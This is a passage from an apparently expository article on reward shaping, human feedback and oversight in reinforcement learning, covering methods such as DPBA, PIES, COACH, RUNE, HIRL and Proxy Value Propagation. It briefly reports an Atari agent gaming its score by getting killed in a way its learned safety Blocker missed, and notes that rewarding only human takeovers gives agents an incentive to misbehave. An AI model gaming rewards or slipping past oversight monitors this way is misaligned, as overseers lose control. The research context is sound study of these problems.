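Once DPBA's Φ has settled, the average shaping reward equals the advice, so a greedy agent learns from the task's reward plus whatever the overseer chose to add. Earlier proofs showed that arbitrary additions can change the best policy, so DPBA's success at reproducing the advice is a reason to doubt that it always preserves that policy.

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* located the error. Harutyunyan and colleagues had added up the shaping rewards from the first step of training. All the intermediate terms cancel, as they should, leaving −Φ₀(s, a), which is zero if the potential starts at zero. But the agent updates its Q-values throughout training, and each visit to an action starts a new sum. For a visit at time t, the amount left over is −Φₜ(s, a), so

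shaped Q(s, a) = original Q(s, a) − Φₜ(s, a)

The original calculation is correct only for the first action of the run, because the potential may no longer be zero by the next visit.

Advice about actions leaves a different amount for each action in a state, whereas a potential over states would leave the same amount for all of them.

The overseer who wrongly prefers the front desk gives advice of 6 for each desk delivery and none for other actions. At η = 0.5, the first desk delivery earns a shaping reward of 0 because Φ is still zero. The second earns 3, the third 4.5, and later ones approach 6. The desk's Q-value therefore rises toward 10, above the courtyard's 9, just as it would if the overseer had added 6 to the reward. Adding back the initial potential changes nothing because it was zero.

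The researchers tested this in a grid of four squares, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and bad advice that gave 1 for moving away from it. The discount factor was only 0.3, but that was high enough for the full advice to make avoiding the goal more rewarding than reaching it. An agent next to the goal can get 1 by entering it, or 1/(1 − 0.3²), about 1.1, by repeatedly stepping away and coming back.

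DPBA did not converge to the best policy in this grid. To check whether the agent had stopped exploring too soon, the researchers raised the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5, but this did not help. The agent had enough experience of the goal, but its value estimates were wrong.

### The correction makes good advice harmful

The fix is to add the current potential when choosing an action:

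choose the action a with the highest Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a)

For the robot with the misguided overseer, this gives 10 − 6 = 4 for the desk and 9 for the courtyard, so the robot crosses the courtyard. In the four-square grid, the corrected agent also found the best policy despite the bad advice.

The researchers then gave the agent good advice, and it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Good advice makes Φ increasingly negative for the recommended action, and the corrected rule adds this negative value immediately. The compensating shaping rewards reach the Q-value more slowly, because the agent calculated the earlier ones from less negative potentials.

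In the two-action example, action A gives a reward of 0.5 and B gives 1. All Q-values and Φ start at 0, and both step sizes are 0.5. The overseer correctly advises B, giving it an advice reward of 1. The first time the agent tries B, the shaping reward is 0 and B's Q-value rises to 0.5. But Φ for B falls to −0.5, so B's score stays at 0. The score rises to 0.25 after the second try and 0.5 after the third. Without advice, B's score would be its Q-value, which would be 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 after the same three tries.

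The score still approaches B's true value of 1. But a greedy agent that breaks ties in favour of A would leave B after the first try, raise A's estimate to 0.25, and return to B only through random exploration. Without advice, the same agent would have stayed with B. The guarantee therefore holds in the long run, but the overseer's advice, though correct, has made the problem harder.

Correcting the values therefore removes the advice's useful influence along with its unwanted influence. In DPBA, the advice helped because it inflated the value of good actions, but in the corrected version the agent subtracts that inflation before choosing an action.

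### PIES: a bias that runs out

The researchers' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the task's reward unchanged. The agent learns ordinary Q-values from the reward and learns Φ separately from the advice, in the same way as DPBA. It combines them only when choosing:

choose the action a with the highest Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign is there because Φ holds the negated advice. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. With C = 50, the bias is at half strength after 25 episodes and gone after 50.

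In the two-action example, trying B once now raises both its Q-value and its bias to 0.5, for a score of 1, well ahead of A. In the desk example, the bias still favours the desk at first, but as the robot tries both options, its Q-values approach 4 for the desk and 9 for the courtyard. With the bias at full strength, the desk scores about 10, but the courtyard is ahead once ξ falls below 5/6.

The guarantee holds because the advice never enters the Q-values' target. When ξ reaches zero, the agent becomes an ordinary learner that starts from the Q-values its experience has produced. Under the usual conditions, those estimates converge to the true values from any starting point, but only if the agent keeps trying every action and keeps learning after the bias has gone. For example, a robot that made all 50 biased deliveries at the desk and then acted greedily would keep delivering there because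 it would never try the alternatives.

PIES resembles action biasing, but its bias includes the value of future advice as well as approval for the current action. If the overseer gives 2 for ringing the bell and says nothing about crossing, action biasing adds no bias in the lobby. PIES gives crossing a bias of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 once Φ has spread back from the bell. This helps an overseer who can recognise success but doesn't comment on every step toward it.

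In the four-square grid, PIES found the best policy even when the advice was bad. Good advice helped it learn faster than the unaided agent, but only slightly because the task was so easy. The gains were clearer in the 20 by 20 gridworld and in a pole-balancing task of up to 200 steps, where PIES beat both the unaided agent and the corrected DPBA. The researchers gave it only good advice in those two tasks, so the evidence that it recovers from bad advice comes only from the four-square grid.

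They also chose C to suit the advice. The best setting in the small grid was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, and in the larger tasks it was 100 and 200 respectively. An overseer with sincere but mistaken opinions would have no reason to choose the short schedule. With the long one, the agent would still recover in principle, but only after being steered toward the wrong actions for much longer.

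### What kind of guarantee is left

Bahrpeyma's survey, published in August 2026, sorts these methods by how they use guidance and by the strongest guarantee that still holds after later scrutiny. It uses the term "dynamic reward shaping" only for methods that add a reward to the task's own and change the rule for computing it during training. This excludes methods with a fixed rule, even if the added reward varies with the agent's state. It also excludes PIES, which changes only how the agent chooses actions.

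The survey has five classes of guarantee, shown here with methods already described and one more example:

| Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|
| Preserves the best policy exactly | Changing state potentials with matched payments; ADOPS |
| Recovers the best policy as the guidance fades | PIES |
| Has some other formal result | COACH, which has a proof of local convergence |
| Has no such proof, but uses measured task performance to adjust the guidance | A teacher program that changes the weights on extra rewards as the agent improves |
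| Has neither | DPBA, TAMER and Advise |

DPBA's inventors claimed it belonged to the first class, but Bahrpeyma moved it to the last after the flaw was discovered. Methods in the last class can still perform well, as Advise did in Pac-Man.

The first class also certifies only the form of the shaping reward. A program that combines that reward with neural networks and stored experience can still violate the conditions of the proof.

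Bahrpeyma counted 21 methods that add a changing reward to the task's own. Six preserve the best policy exactly, and all six adapt to the agent's experience. None of the methods that adjust the reward according to measured performance preserves the best policy exactly. None of the 21 adds live human feedback to the task's reward. In the methods he reviewed, such feedback either replaced the reward or guided the agent's choices directly. He found papers by following citations from a few central ones, so these gaps may partly reflect how he searched.

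### Letting a trainer step in

Knox and Stone's 2012 paper also introduced simultaneous TAMER+RL, which lets a person start or stop training the agent at any time, rather than having to finish before the agent starts learning from the task's reward.

A weight that shrinks after every episode doesn't suit this arrangement. If the trainer first steps in at episode 200, the weight may already be close to zero, so her feedback would have almost no effect. A constant weight has the opposite problem, because H would keep influencing the agent long after she had left, including in parts of the task she never saw.

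Knox and Stone's solution makes the weight depend on where and when training took place. The program describes each situation and action by a set of features, which can overlap so that similar situations share some of them. Every feature has a trace e between 0 and 1 that records how recently training occurred while the feature was active. During training, each trace rises according to

eᵢ ← min(1, eᵢ + 0.2fᵢ)

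where fᵢ is how active the feature is, from 0 to 1. When no training is taking place, the program multiplies every trace by a constant below 1 at each step. The weight on H is then

β = c × Σ eᵢfᵢ / Σ fᵢ

This is the average of the traces, weighted by how active each feature is, times a maximum weight c.

Suppose there are two features, one for the lobby and one for the courtyard, and the trainer has worked with the robot only in the lobby. Five training steps there raise the lobby's trace to 1, while the courtyard's stays at 0. H then gets 90% of its maximum weight in a spot where the activities are 0.9 for the lobby and 0.1 for the courtyard, and 10% where those values are swapped. If the trainer then leaves and the traces shrink by 1% per step, both weights halve after about 69 steps.

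Increasing H's influence gradually also gives the trainer time to see what the agent has already learned. Knox and Stone wanted the agent to respond quickly enough for the trainer to notice the effect of her feedback, but if it switched to H immediately, she could no longer judge the policy it had learned from the task. Control sharing makes judging the agent harder because the agent switches between the two policies from one step to the next, producing a mixture of good and bad actions that is difficult to rate.

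Researchers tested action biasing and control sharing on Mountain Car and Cart Pole, with one of them as the trainer. The trainer started either at the first episode or after the agent had learned alone for 20 episodes on Mountain Car and 25 on Cart Pole. With either method, the agent earned more reward than it did unaided in every condition. The weakest result, for control sharing on Cart Pole with a late start, was almost twice the unaided agent's reward.

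Early training gave the higher average reward over the whole run, as expected. The researchers also asked whether an agent should start again from nothing when its trainer arrives late. They compared the same number of episodes from the start of training in each group. The agents with prior experience did better in three of four comparisons and about equally well in the fourth, despite receiving fewer episodes of training. Each condition had only three runs, because every run needed its own session with the trainer, so the researchers could not show that any of these differences was statistically significant.

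Once the trainer permanently stops training the agent, H's influence disappears and the agent learns only from the task, much as in PIES. But the trainer controls when that happens. If she keeps training the agent in the same situations, H keeps its weight there, and any mistakes in H continue to affect the agent.

Knox and Stone mention another way to set the weight. Sridharan's method gives H more influence the more its choices agree with those based on the agent's Q-values. This limits the damage from bad advice once the agent knows the task, but it also gives advice the least weight when it disagrees with the agent, which is when good advice could help most.

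### What does silence mean?

Even a trainer who is watching will leave some actions unrated. Advise, which counts "right" and "wrong" labels, normally treats an unrated action as neutral. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues investigated whether the agent could learn something from the absence of a rating.

Twenty-six volunteers first played Pac-Man, then watched videos of other games, pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone saw the same actions, and on average people gave no feedback on 30% of them.

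The volunteers first rated two videos without any instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Both groups rated the same games again, mirrored so that the volunteers would not recognise them.

The researchers used each set of ratings to guide a new agent with Advise, assuming that 70% of labels were correct. The table shows the agent's average score over 1,000 games on each of two boards.

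| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means no mistake | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means room for improvement | 459 | 410 |

People were better teachers than the simulated one, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The simulated teacher knew one policy that always won and labelled any departure from it as bad, even when the other action would also have won, whereas people accepted several good strategies. Tests with a simulated overseer can therefore underestimate how useful human feedback is.

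Telling people that silence meant approval made their feedback less useful. This may be because the instructions also told them to press the "correct" key only when they were sure Pac-Man had taken the best action, which would have left the agent with fewer approvals to learn from.

The agent learned better on both boards from the same feedback when it interpreted silence as "good". That feedback came from people who had received no instructions about silence. Interpreting silence as "good" also worked better for the group who had been told that silence would mean "could have done better".

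Under the formula in Advise, reading silence as approval makthe agent more likely to copy whatever happened in the videos. This may explain the result, rather than people being silent when they approve. At a reliability of 0.7, a single "good" label gives an action a weight of 0.7, a "bad" label gives it 0.3, and an unrated action has 0.5. If an agent has no preference among four actions and silence counts as "good" for one of them, that action's probability rises from 25% to 32%. If silence counts as "bad", it falls to 17%.

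Copying was a good idea here because the actions in the videos were better than random ones. Cederborg and colleagues checked this by labelling every action in the videos "good", regardless of what people had said, and then every action "bad". The "good" labels worked significantly better. They caution that this accounts for part of the benefit, and that finding out what people mean requires other tasks.

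When an agent learns while someone is watching, many of its early actions are close to random, and treating each unrated one as approved would reinforce poor choices. The study could not test this, because the volunteers had given all their feedback before learning began. The meaning of silence may also change as the agent improves. Cederborg and colleagues cite a finding by Isbell and others that people stop giving positive rewards once an agent seems to have learned the task.

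### Praise that shrinks as the agent improves

Ratings also change as the agent learns. Bahrpeyma credits MacGlashan and colleagues, who introduced COACH in 2017, with showing that people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy. Trainers tend to reward improvement over what the agent can already do, so an action they praised enthusiastically at first may get little praise once it is routine.

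COACH therefore treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage under the agent's current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ π(b)Q(s, b)

The sum runs over all actions b, and π(b) is the probability that the agent takes each one. The robot's values in the lobby are always 4 for the desk and 9 for the courtyard if it rings the bell afterwards, but the advantages change as its habits do:

| How often the robot crosses | Average value | Advantage of crossing | Advantage of the desk |
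|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| 100% | 9 | 0 | −5 |

A model that treats these ratings as fixed scores can end up preferring the worse action. Suppose the robot begins by leaving every parcel on the lobby floor, which earns nothing, and the overseer rates only the new habit the robot is taking up. The first desk delivery gets 4. Desk deliveries get 2 once the robot makes them half the time and 0 once it always makes them, for an average of 2. The robot then discovers the courtyard, and crossing it gets 5, 2.5, and 0 at the same stages, for an average of 2.5. One more rating of 0 lowers that average to 1.9. A TAMER agent that stores these averages in a table would now go back to the desk, although the overseer's view of the two actions has not changed.

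COACH avoids this by using each rating to adjust the policy the agent has at that moment. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a rating of 0 leaves the policy unchanged. The robot that always crosses therefore keeps crossing when the praise stops. COACH depends on the overseer rating improvement. If she kept giving 4 for every desk delivery out of politeness, COACH would keep reinforcing desk deliveries.

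Advise has a similar problem. If the overseer labelled the desk "right" ten times when the robot was still leaving parcels on the floor, and her standards have since risen, she needs to give ten "wrong" labels to cancel the earlier ones.

Simply turning the ratings into a changing potential does not avoid the difficulty either. Bahrpeyma warns that if the potential depends on the agent's own policy, the proof applies to a larger problem, in which that policy is part of the state. The proof therefore does not establish that the best policy for the original task stays the same.

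## How can a learned model of human preferences direct exploration?

A model trained on an overseer's judgements can reward the agent for trying certain behaviour, choose the states it explores from, or override its actions while it explores. The model's errors mostly waste time if they affect only where the agent explores, but they can end up in the final policy if they enter the agent's rewards or values.

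The basic designs date from 2017 to 2023. Work from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about reducing the human attention needed or handling overseers' mistakes.

### Rewarding disagreement between reward models

An agent that learns only from a reward model must both find behaviour the overseer likes and produce behaviour for the overseer to judge. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) introduced RUNE, a method that encourages the agent to do the second.

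RUNE trains three reward models on the same comparisons. The models start from different random parameters and receive the data in different random batches. They tend to agree about behaviour similar to what the overseer has judged, and to disagree about the rest. The agent's reward is

r = mean + βₜ × standard deviation, with βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the three predictions for the current state and action. Liang and colleagues set β₀ to 0.05 and tried values of ρ from 0.001 down to 0.00001, so the weight on disagreement halves after about 700 to 69,000 training steps, depending on ρ. The bonus also shrinks as new comparisons bring the models' predictions closer together.

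Suppose the three models score the delivery robot's options in the courtyard. Ringing the bell scores 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and dumping the parcel on the bench scores −0.9, −0.5 and −0.1. The means are 0.5 and −0.5, but both standard deviations are 0.33, so both actions get the same initial bonus of about 0.016. An action that all three models score at 0.9 gets no bonus.

The bonus therefore draws the agent toward behaviour whose approval is uncertain, even if the overseer turns out to dislike it. Only the mean draws it toward approved behaviour. The mean can also be much larger on any single step, because it ranges from −1 to 1 while the bonus stays below 0.06.

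If the robot dumps a few parcels, the overseer can reject the result, and the models will then all give dumping a low score. The program also uses the models' disagreement to select which clips to show the overseer. Liang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way ended up closer to the true reward. But RUNE gives the robot no bonus for exploring where all three models make the same mistake. If the overseer has always preferred desk deliveries, the models will all score those higher, and the robot will get no bonus for checking the courtyard.

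Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot-arm tasks. The overseer was a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The table shows some of the final success rates as means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Without RUNE | With RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 0.94 ± 0.08 | 0.99 ± 0.02 |
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.80 ± 0.40 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
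| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 0.64 ± 0.45 | 0.80 ± 0.40 |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.35 ± 0.31 | 0.51 ± 0.27 |

RUNE also learned faster than three general exploration bonuses, which reward unfamiliar states or outcomes that are hard to predict. The final success rates are weaker evidence. A result of 0.80 ± 0.40 would result if four runs always succeeded and the fifth always failed, so the improvement on Sweep Into could be due to a single run. The simulated overseer's answers were also always consistent. A real person's inconsistent answers could keep the models disagreeing about behaviour the agent has already explored.

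### Using comparisons only to choose where to explore

*Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (Torne, Balsells and colleagues, 2023) introduces Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), a method that uses the overseer's comparisons only to influence where the agent explores, not in the reward.

HuGE applies to tasks with a known goal state, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. The overseer looks at two states the agent has reached and picks the one closer to the goal. A neural network fits these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives an estimated distance d(s) for each state. The agent then picks a state to return to, with probability

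P(s) = exp(−αd(s)) / Σ exp(−αd(s′))

The sum runs over all states reached so far. The agent uses its current policy to return to the chosen state, then acts at random, which may lead it to new states.

The policy, which takes a state and a goal as input, learns from these trips through hindsight relabelling. The program treats each state the robot reached as if it had been the goal, and trains the policy to repeat the actions that led there. If the robot sets out for the workshop but ends up at the bench, its actions are still an example of how to reach the bench. This step does not use the overseer's preferences.

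This limits the harm from wrong feedback. Suppose the robot has reached the desk and the courtyard, and mistaken comparisons make the desk look 3 units closer to the workshop than the courtyard is. At α = 1, the robot explores from the courtyard 5% of the time, compared with 50% without feedback, so it needs about ten times as many trips to explore from there the same number of times. At α = 0.2, it explores from the courtyard 35% of the time. A low α reduces the harm from bad feedback but also the benefit of good feedback. If the designer had used the same distances as a reward, the robot would have learned to go to the desk.

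Torne and colleagues argue that wrong or missing feedback slows exploration but does not stop the agent from converging to the best policy. In their simulations, agents needed more steps when the comparisons were noisier, but still solved the task even with a lot of noise. In practice, a long enough delay can use up the training budget. The protection also depends on a separately specified goal, because if the overseer's approval is the only definition of success, the policy has no independent goal to learn.

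On six simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, HuGE eventually did as well as a version that always explored from the best available state, and it did better than an agent that used the comparisons to learn a reward. These tests used simulated feedback. The researchers also recruited 109 people from 13 countries, none with relevant expertise, to guide a simulated robot in a kitchen, and suggested that each provide 30 labels, which took less than two minutes on average. The resulting 2,678 labels worked better than the simulated feedback, and better than 1,670 labels from four people.

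On a real robot, HuGE learned to pick up and place an object with about 130 labels over 20 hours, and to draw with 150 labels over 6 hours. In both cases the policy had first learned from five demonstrations.

*CueLearner*, a more recent method, also keeps the overseer's judgement out of the reward, but uses it to adjust individual actions. Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *CueLearner*, ask the overseer for a direction of improvement, such as "more to the left". A neural network φ learns to predict these corrections, and the program applies them repeatedly:

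a ← a + φ(s, a)

The correction process stops when the corrections become very small or it reaches a set limit. During training, the agent follows the corrected actions in every other episode, and the corrections end after a fixed number of episodes. The agent learns its values from the task's reward throughout.

In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 labels cut training by about a third. Simple good-or-bad ratings needed five times as many labels for the same speed-up. In a navigation task where an unguided agent made little progress, 350 to 500 labels were enough, although 50 to 100 demonstrations worked as well. Simulated overseers supplied the labels in these comparisons. The researchers also trained a navigation policy with real human feedback, and collecting 500 labels took 40 minutes.

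### Blocking actions outright

In some tasks, a single bad exploratory action can do serious damage. For these tasks, *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) proposed Human Intervention RL (HIRL), in which a person checks every action before it takes effect. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty. The person's decisions are then used to train a classifier called the Blocker, which does the checking for the rest of training.

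The researchers tested HIRL on Atari games and declared certain outcomes catastrophic. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. After 4.5 hours of human oversight, the Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games, and the agents still learned to play well. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

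Penalizing agents heavily for each catastrophe, without blocking their actions, made catastrophes much rarer but never eliminated them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once the agent avoided the forbidden zone, it no longer got new examples of the penalty, and further training changed the network. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Eventually it had to repeat the mistake to relearn to avoid it. Unlike in the earlier cases, where a bias had to fade, the agent needed permanent guidance to stay safe.

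HIRL was less successful in Road Runner, where the agent had to avoid dying on the first level. It reduced deaths by a factor of 50, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Agents can score more points in this game by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed, which the Blocker failed to detect as dangerous. Deaths rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

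The human time required is

time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took about 4.4 hours of human time, at 0.8 seconds per observation. It took this little time only because the untrained agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 observations, and at that rate collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that an equivalent experiment on Montezuma's Revenge would take at least a year of human time.

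The Blocker saves a lot of work compared with constant supervision. In a shorter version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) report that labelling 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours. They say supervising all 5 million frames would take 125 hours, but at their stated rate it would take 500.

### Turning takeovers into values

When a person takes over from an agent, they show both what it should do and what it should not have done. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use both pieces of information, and their agent needs no task reward. Whenever the person overrides the agent, training pushes the Q-value of the human action toward +1 and that of the agent's intended action toward −1 by minimising

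(Q(s, human action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent action) + 1)²

Ordinary value updates, with every reward set to zero, then spread these values to other states. Suppose the robot is about to dump a parcel on the bench when the overseer takes over and rings the bell. If the value of ringing reaches 1, the value of crossing the courtyard becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Using the desk ends the delivery, so its value is 0. The robot now prefers to cross, although the overseer has given no feedback in the lobby.

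The program cannot simply give a reward of +1 for human actions and −1 for rejected ones. A rejected action never takes effect, so the state that would have followed is unknown and a normal value update is impossible. The program can reward only the human actions, which gives the agent an incentive to misbehave so that the person takes over. In a preliminary experiment by Peng and colleagues, a policy trained this way failed to learn anything, however much the person helped.

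The main comparison used a driving simulator in which a person intervened through a keyboard. The table shows how often the trained agent reached its destination on new roads without help.

| Method | Total training steps | Steps under human control | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, a standard agent using the task's reward | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| HG-DAgger, which imitates the human's actions | 51,000 | 39,000 | 0.045 |
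| IWR, which gives extra weight to interventions | 45,000 | 35,800 | 0.465 |
| Proxy Value Propagation without value updates | 40,500 | 13,500 | 0.220 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 40,000 | 14,600 | 0.857 |

Without spreading the values, the success rate fell from 0.857 to 0.220. Human oversight also reduced crashes during training to about 77, compared with 1,740 for TD3. The success rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint of each run. The study had only five participants.

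Peng and colleagues removed random exploration from the agent, so much of its useful new experience came from the person's driving. People found a jittery car exhausting to supervise and had trouble reacting when it suddenly swerved. In a second driving simulator, the agent succeeded 20% of the time with random actions and 73% without them.

The method assumes that people always demonstrate the right action. It does not reduce the influence of the +1 and −1 labels over time, and it has no task reward that could correct them. If the overseer kept steering the robot back to the desk, the robot would not learn from its training that the workshop was better.

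### When the corrections and the reward are both flawed

A task reward can help correct an overseer's mistakes, but designers often get the reward wrong too. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) train an agent on both the overseer's corrections and the reward, because they expect the two to usually be wrong in different situations.

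Their method, ICoPro, doesn't require anyone to watch the agent live. The overseer reviews short recordings and suggests a better action where one is needed. The researchers limited these corrections to at most 1% of the agent's steps. Training then minimises a margin loss:

max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, corrected action)

The maximum runs over all actions a. The margin m(a) is zero for the corrected action and a fixed positive number C for every other action. If the bench has a Q-value of 3, the bell has 2 and C is 1, correcting the robot to ring the bell gives a loss of (3 + 1) − 2 = 2. The loss reaches zero once the bell's value is at least 1 higher than the bench's. The correction therefore ranks the chosen action above the others but lets their values match the scale of the rewards, which the fixed targets in Proxy Value Propagation prevent.

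ICoPro first trains the network on the corrections, then trains it on the flawed reward while still applying the margin loss. In states without a correction, it uses the best action according to an earlier copy of the network as a provisional label. This spreads the effect of a few corrections and keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.

Jiang and colleagues used previously trained agents as simulated overseers in most of their tests. These are some of the average Atari scores with the larger number of corrections:

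| Game | Simulated overseer | Reward only | Corrections only | Adapted Proxy Value Propagation, with reward | ICoPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 758 | 771 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 21 | 13 | 62 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 799 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 7,729 | 23,344 |

Combining the overseer's corrections with the simplified reward usually worked better than using either alone, although in the Atari game Alien the corrections alone did just as well. The Atari results are a poor test of the idea that the two sources make different mistakes, because the simulated overseers had learned from the same simplified reward. In the driving tests, the overseer had learned from a different reward, and ICoPro again did well with several flawed rewards.

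The method also tolerated wrong corrections. Replacing up to about a quarter of them with random actions did little harm, and when half were random, the agent still did significantly better than the overseer that produced them. Random mistakes are relatively easy to overcome because they don't consistently favour one wrong action. In most cases, the agent also overcame the mistakes of weaker overseers, which chose badly both when to intervene and what to suggest.

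A small study with real people used fewer than 500 corrections per task. In the driving task, the ICoPro agent crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for an agent that only imitated the same corrections. In Seaquest, where the reward did not properly credit rescuing divers, the agent taught by people rescued an average of 3.2 divers per game. The agent taught by the simulated overseer rescued 1.9, even though it trained for 46 times as many steps.

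### Automating the overseer

A learning agent can save human effort by asking for help less often. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) tested a simulated robot that asked only when its progress stalled or reversed. It learned to pick up a cube every time while using 13.2% of its query budget, about half as much as a robot that always asked. But a robot that asked at random also succeeded every time, using 12.6%, so the test gives little reason to prefer the progress-based rule.

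Another option is to automate the interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a separate agent that decides when to take over, what to do and when to hand back control. This agent learns alongside the robot's policy, with a person as a safety backstop. The paper also describes an earlier method, RLIF, that gives the policy a negative reward whenever a person starts to intervene. RLIF relies on the person to recognise when something is going wrong, which may be easier than knowing how to fix it, so the person's corrective actions don't need to be near-optimal.

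A general-purpose language model can also stand in for the overseer without first learning from a particular person. ELLM (Du et al., 2023) prompts a language model with a description of the agent's situation to suggest goals, then rewards the agent for achieving them. Motif (Klissarov et al., 2023) has a language model compare pairs of text captions from the game NetHack and trains a reward model on the resulting preferences. Agents trained only on this reward got higher game scores than agents trained directly on the score. Q-shaping (2024) instead uses a language model's estimates to shape the agent's Q-values.

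Bad advice has different effects in these designs. In ELLM, the agent can earn reward for achieving a useless goal. In Motif, a mistaken preference stays in the reward as long as the agent trains on it. In Q-shaping, the task's rewards can correct a wrong estimate of an action's value, but only if the agent tries that action.

The 2025 and 2026 tests described earlier, with GPT-5 and with the key-and-door task, suggest that good advice can help, but they provide less evidence about the harm bad advice can do. Agents could rely too heavily on GPT-5's suggestions, and the language model in the key-and-door task was almost never wrong.

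Small differences in the accuracy of suggestions can matter a lot in long tasks. Suppose an agent follows every suggestion and must make 50 correct moves in a row, with no chance to recover from an error. If each suggestion independently has a 99% chance of being right, the agent succeeds 61% of the time. If the chance is 90%, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts. An agent that also learns from its own rewards can do better, provided it sometimes departs from the suggestions.

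## How does a language model's starting policy limit what it explores?

A language model explores by sampling its own answers. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-rewarded answers more likely. The model learns only from the answers it samples, and when reinforcement learning begins, its earlier training determines which answers it is likely to sample.

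A language model learns to predict a huge amount of text in pretraining, then to imitate example answers in supervised fine-tuning. Like the initial value estimates in tabular reinforcement learning, these stages determine what the agent tries first. Whoever writes or selects the example answers therefore steers exploration before the model receives any reward.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

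Training usually includes a KL penalty, which is a cost for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a reference policy, π_ref. The reference is typically the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, as Wu, Shi and colleagues note in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026). For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The sums run over all possible answers y, and r(y) is the reward for answer y. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving π away from π_ref. The second sum is the KL divergence of π from π_ref, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

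The policy that maximises this objective is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π\*(y)]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is −β times the KL divergence of π from π\*, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

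If a model's starting policy gave an answer zero probability, reinforcement learning could not raise that probability, however large the reward. The softmax that produces token probabilities never outputs an exact zero, so this doesn't strictly happen. But Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would include them.

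Moving π_ref inside the exponential shows what kind of bias it is:

π\*(y) ∝ exp( [r(y) + β log π_ref(y)] / β )

This is softmax choice at temperature β, with β log π_ref(y) added to each answer's reward. The added term acts as a deduction because the logarithm of a probability is never positive, and the deduction is smaller for more likely answers. At β = 0.1, an answer with a starting probability of 0.5 loses 0.07 points, one with a probability of 0.001 loses 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a million loses 1.38.

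The influence of an initial value estimate shrinks each time the agent tries the action. The penalty for a rare answer stays the same even after a million samples and with a perfectly accurate reward model, unless the designer changes the objective. ProRL, a method for long training runs, periodically resets the reference policy, and some other methods drop the penalty. Even then, the starting policy determines which answers the model samples first.

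### A better answer that almost never appears

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The model initially gives A with probability 0.999 and B with probability 0.001, and B's reward is 1 higher than A's. At β = 0.1, the reward multiplies B's odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which turns odds of 1 to 999 into about 22 to 1. The best policy therefore gives B about 96% of the time.

A strong enough penalty can also change which answer the best policy favours. At β = 0.5, B loses 3.45 points for being rare and gains only 1 in reward, so the best policy gives it 0.7% of the time. At β = 0.1, the objective favours B, but B is hard to find because only 0.8% of eight-sample batches contain it.

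What happens when B is absent depends on the learning rule. A common one for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

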